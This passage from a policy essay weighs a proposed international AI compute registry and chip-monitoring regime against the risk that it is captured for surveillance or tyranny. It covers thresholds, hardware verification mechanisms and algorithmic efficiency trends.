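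That is a strong reply to anyone who prefers an unregulated race, but a much weaker one to someone who wants a narrower agreement, because it doesn't show that every power in the draft is necessary. Scher and colleagues offer only brief suggestions for safeguards: multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency. They also cite precedents such as export controls, nuclear inspections and the US government's already extensive surveillance, though the last will reassure few critics.

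Two details of the draft make it harder to rely on narrow authority. First, it would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. On the usual assumptions, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, so the rule leaves a wide safety margin, but it would also cover a university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers. Second, the draft is deliberately written so that only a few parties are needed to amend the agreement, which would allow a quick response to new developments but also make it easier to widen the monitoring.

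### How much a registry would add

Some researchers take a position between these, supporting some monitoring of compute but only for the largest projects. Sastry and colleagues, for example, propose excluding small-scale computing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that it is unclear how much harm the misuse of chip monitoring would add, because authoritarian governments already have facial recognition, internet censorship and many other digital surveillance tools.

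A government that already reads its citizens' messages would gain little from learning which of them rent chips. A registry could add more in countries where the police lack such tools or need a court's permission to use them. It could also expose people otherwise beyond the government's reach, such as an exile who rents a server abroad. Existing surveillance can even make the new records more useful, because an agency can match them against data it already holds.

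Given the uncertainty, O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and tell owners what information their chips share. They also suggest that chips could block forbidden work instead of reporting it. That would leave less data for anyone who seized control of the system, but whoever set the rules could then stop a newspaper's or laboratory's work, which might be worse for it than being watched.

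Developers who fear that monitoring will leak their discoveries to rivals may hurry to use those discoveries first. A registry with a reputation for leaks could then speed up the race it was meant to slow, a cost that supporters of verification should take seriously.

### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that such a catastrophe and a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, and that a global regime would halve the risk of the catastrophe. The regime would then remove five percentage points of risk if the catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening, but only half a point if it had a 1 per cent chance. With the earlier, invented figure of a 33 per cent chance of capture over twenty years, and one capture in ten leading to permanent tyranny, the regime would also add 3.3 points of risk. That is worth accepting in the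 first case but not in the second.

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the fear is not confined to a fringe, but it measures opinion rather than the risk itself. The Internet Governance Project disputes that self-improving software would become an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also notes that humanity is still here three years after the first prominent call for a pause, but this is weak evidence about systems more capable than any yet built.

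The result is just as sensitive to the probability that a capture leads to permanent tyranny. If that probability were only one in a hundred, the regime would add 0.33 points and would be worth having even at the lower estimate of AI risk. Past misuse of registers gives some idea of how capture happens, but none of those registers was global, so we can't estimate this probability from history. It must depend heavily on what the registry contains. A system that could see and stop every large computation would be much more useful to a dictator than a stolen list of chips and owners.

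The remaining disagreement is about whether a narrow registry would stay narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. After eight years, the upper end of the estimate for protective hardware, one H100 could train it in under five days. A regulator determined to prevent anyone from training that model would by then have to monitor individual chips.

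Both sides recognise this trend. Opponents of a global regime expect it to end in a police state. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not work, which is one of their reasons for restricting research into better algorithms. Those restrictions might protect owners of small machines from monitoring, but they would mean policing what scientists may study and publish.

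Baker and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both outcomes. They doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. Verification would cover only the most advanced projects of the day, which use thousands of chips for months, and perhaps eventually only projects that use hundreds of thousands of chips. This would give people time to build defences against each new capability before it became cheap. The threshold could then rise as the technology advanced, and small users would never have to enter the registry.

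Leaving small machines alone works only if the defences work. Scher and colleagues think that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, will be much easier to create than to stop. If they are right, doing so means accepting a danger that grows every year. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours restraint in principle, but says the hard questions are whether particular forms of it are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. For a compute registry, the hardest question may be what its supporters would do once a dangerous model could fit below the threshold.
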